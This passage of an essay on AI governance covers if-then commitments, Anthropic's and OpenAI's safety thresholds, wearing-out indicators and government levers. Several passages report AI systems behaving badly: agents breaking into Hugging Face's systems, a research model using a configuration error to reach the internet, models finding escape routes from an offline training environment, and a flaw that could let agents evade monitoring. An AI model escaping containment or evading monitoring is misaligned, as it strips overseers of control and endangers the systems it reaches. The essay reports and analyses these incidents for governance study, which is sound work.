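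His example is a book that takes five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80 percent of its expected value. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, it would keep less than half. A portfolio makes sense under either estimate, but the right mix depends heavily on the odds, which people disagree about.

Some people have proposed applying Robust Decision Making and policy pathways to AI, using simulations of companies, governments and users. An organisation could then draft a bill and earn the right officials' trust before a crisis such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

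Applications to AI are mainly sketches so far, and apparently nobody has completed a study of AI governance as a whole using this approach. Analysts had river models for the Colorado, but they have no accepted model of how AI progress, politics and accidents affect one another. Companies and militaries also often keep the most informative indicators secret.

### If-then commitments

Companies have gone further than modellers in linking actions to indicators. Holden Karnofsky explained the method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if an AI model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be that capable can still agree on what to do if it is. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the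 main users of the idea, and later joined the company.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In each, the company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and lists the safeguards it must apply if a test is positive. The indicator is a capability, the trigger point is a threshold and the levers are safeguards, restrictions and pauses. The company controls every part of its framework and can change it.

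Anthropic used that right in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this promise and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had come to think that if it paused alone, it would only let less careful companies take the lead. This may be true, but it concerns the drawbacks of acting rather than the danger, so it does badly on the first question in the test for a moved threshold.

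Anthropic partly replaced the promise with public goals that have deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one goal, which was for Anthropic's own methods of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants in its reward programme by 1 January 2027. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October. Outsiders can check the date, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

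### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company paused part of its training for two weeks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources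 to safety.

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. Two days later the company began releasing it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

The threshold therefore affected what OpenAI released and to whom. The two-day gap could mean that the company had prepared well, since it had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, or that it was too easily satisfied with its own work. Outsiders have trouble telling which, because the framework left the final decision to the company.

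Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after blocking their internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found several new ways out, which the company then closed.

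The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

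An accident led to the September pause, and an accident was half the reason for the August one. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas these incidents showed what the models did without authorisation and how weak the barriers around them were. OpenAI could add such escapes to its list of indicators and decide in advance how long training should stop and who must confirm the repairs.

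### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human involvement. People would have less and less time to check each new model before it helped build the next.

Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold among those the company had updated by August.

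That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved thought it probably had not.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November. It estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks, or standard tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures, and adds that METR was confident faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of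 it, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Both ends of that interval are plausible, so the evidence could not show whether Anthropic had crossed a line drawn at 2. Outsiders cannot check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, the evidence behind this indicator cannot safely be published in full, so the best available check is an outside evaluator with access to it and the freedom to disagree.

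Five days later Anthropic announced, in a document for investors ahead of its first sale of shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. Its policy allows this, with good reason, since benchmark scores show progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had once failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But it did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so nobody outside the company can test its forecast.

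Like the 2026 rules for very low levels of Lake Mead, the threshold mostly requires closer scrutiny, and crossing it did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Zinner describes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and strengthen security. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone.

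Soon afterwards, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's policy no longer required it to use this lever, and the company itself would decide when conditions were good enough to end the delay.

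Shareholders may make this harder next time. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November. A trust with a duty to Anthropic's mission can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but legal experts told NPR that the founders and other shareholders could together dissolve the trust during a dispute about delaying a model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

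### Indicators that wear out

AI indicators can stop being useful within months. METR warned in May 2026 that its time horizons were unreliable above 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to test the best models. If the government in the first table prepares well enough to need only eight months, its trigger point is 40 or 72 hours, which METR's tests could not reliably measure. To benefit from its preparation, it would also have to pay for harder tests.

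Benchmarks have the same problem, because a test on which every new model scores close to 100 percent can no longer show which model is more dangerous. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026 Astra had solved nearly all of a corrected set, and that Epoch considered the level exhausted.

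Lawmakers have often used the cost of training a model, or the amount of computation used, as a proxy for how dangerous it is. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best, built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue for definitions that a regulator can update. The $6 million understates the cost of development because it leaves out earlier experiments and research, but those expenses might not have counted toward the bill's threshold either.

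The choice of measure also matters when companies track their own research. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as in 2021–2025. Staff who used its best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A trigger point based on code would have been reached much earlier than one based on results, and a company can produce more code without making more progress.

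Outsiders also see the evidence late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that an estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included Anthropic's unreleased models. A reader who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that one good model had made the trend look steeper. Governments that rely on public releases will therefore tend to underestimate how fast the companies are moving.

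### What governments can do now

Governments have acquired several legal powers over frontier AI since 2024, but they have connected few of them to a measure of danger:

| Lever | Status | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: extra safety duties for the most capable models | enforceable since August 2026 | normally, more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training |
| EU: orders to restrict or withdraw a model, and fines | available since August 2026 | the European Commission's judgement |
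| California: duty to publish and follow a safety framework | in force since January 2026 | more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| California: duty to report serious incidents | in force since January 2026 | an incident |
| New York: similar duties | from January 2027 | company size and computation, or an incident |
| White House accord: internal controls and outside auditors | signed in September 2026 | nothing; it is voluntary |

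The European Union has the strongest of these levers. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models pass the computing threshold have the extra duties, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. But no test result or incident automatically leads to a restriction. The Commission has to decide to impose one, and most of the companies it would act against are American.

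California's law requires large developers to publish their own frameworks, including their thresholds, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation if it does not follow its framework. This gives some force to the companies' if-then commitments, although companies are free to write weak ones. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither this law nor New York's allows the state to stop a release.

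At the federal level, the United States mainly has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. It has no legal force. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord encourages steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken when it let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees.

Amodei now wants Congress to go further. He proposes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI self-improvement. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work.

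This would be a trigger point, because the restriction would start without anybody having to prove danger. Its effect would depend heavily on how long it lasted. METR learned of three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, a month or two apart. A 14-day wait would have taken up only a small part of the time before each model's successor was complete, while a 90-day wait would probably have kept each model out of work on the next. Companies would also have an incentive to argue that a new model was only an update, a distinction that already causes trouble under the European law.

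Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to the proposal because Amodei had not explained who would control the officials in charge, and because he expected large companies to end up writing rules to suit themselves. Anthropic's delay may also put it behind its competitors, since Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic had asked AI companies in June to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's later call for slower development, but President Trump opposed it. A speed limit would need his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
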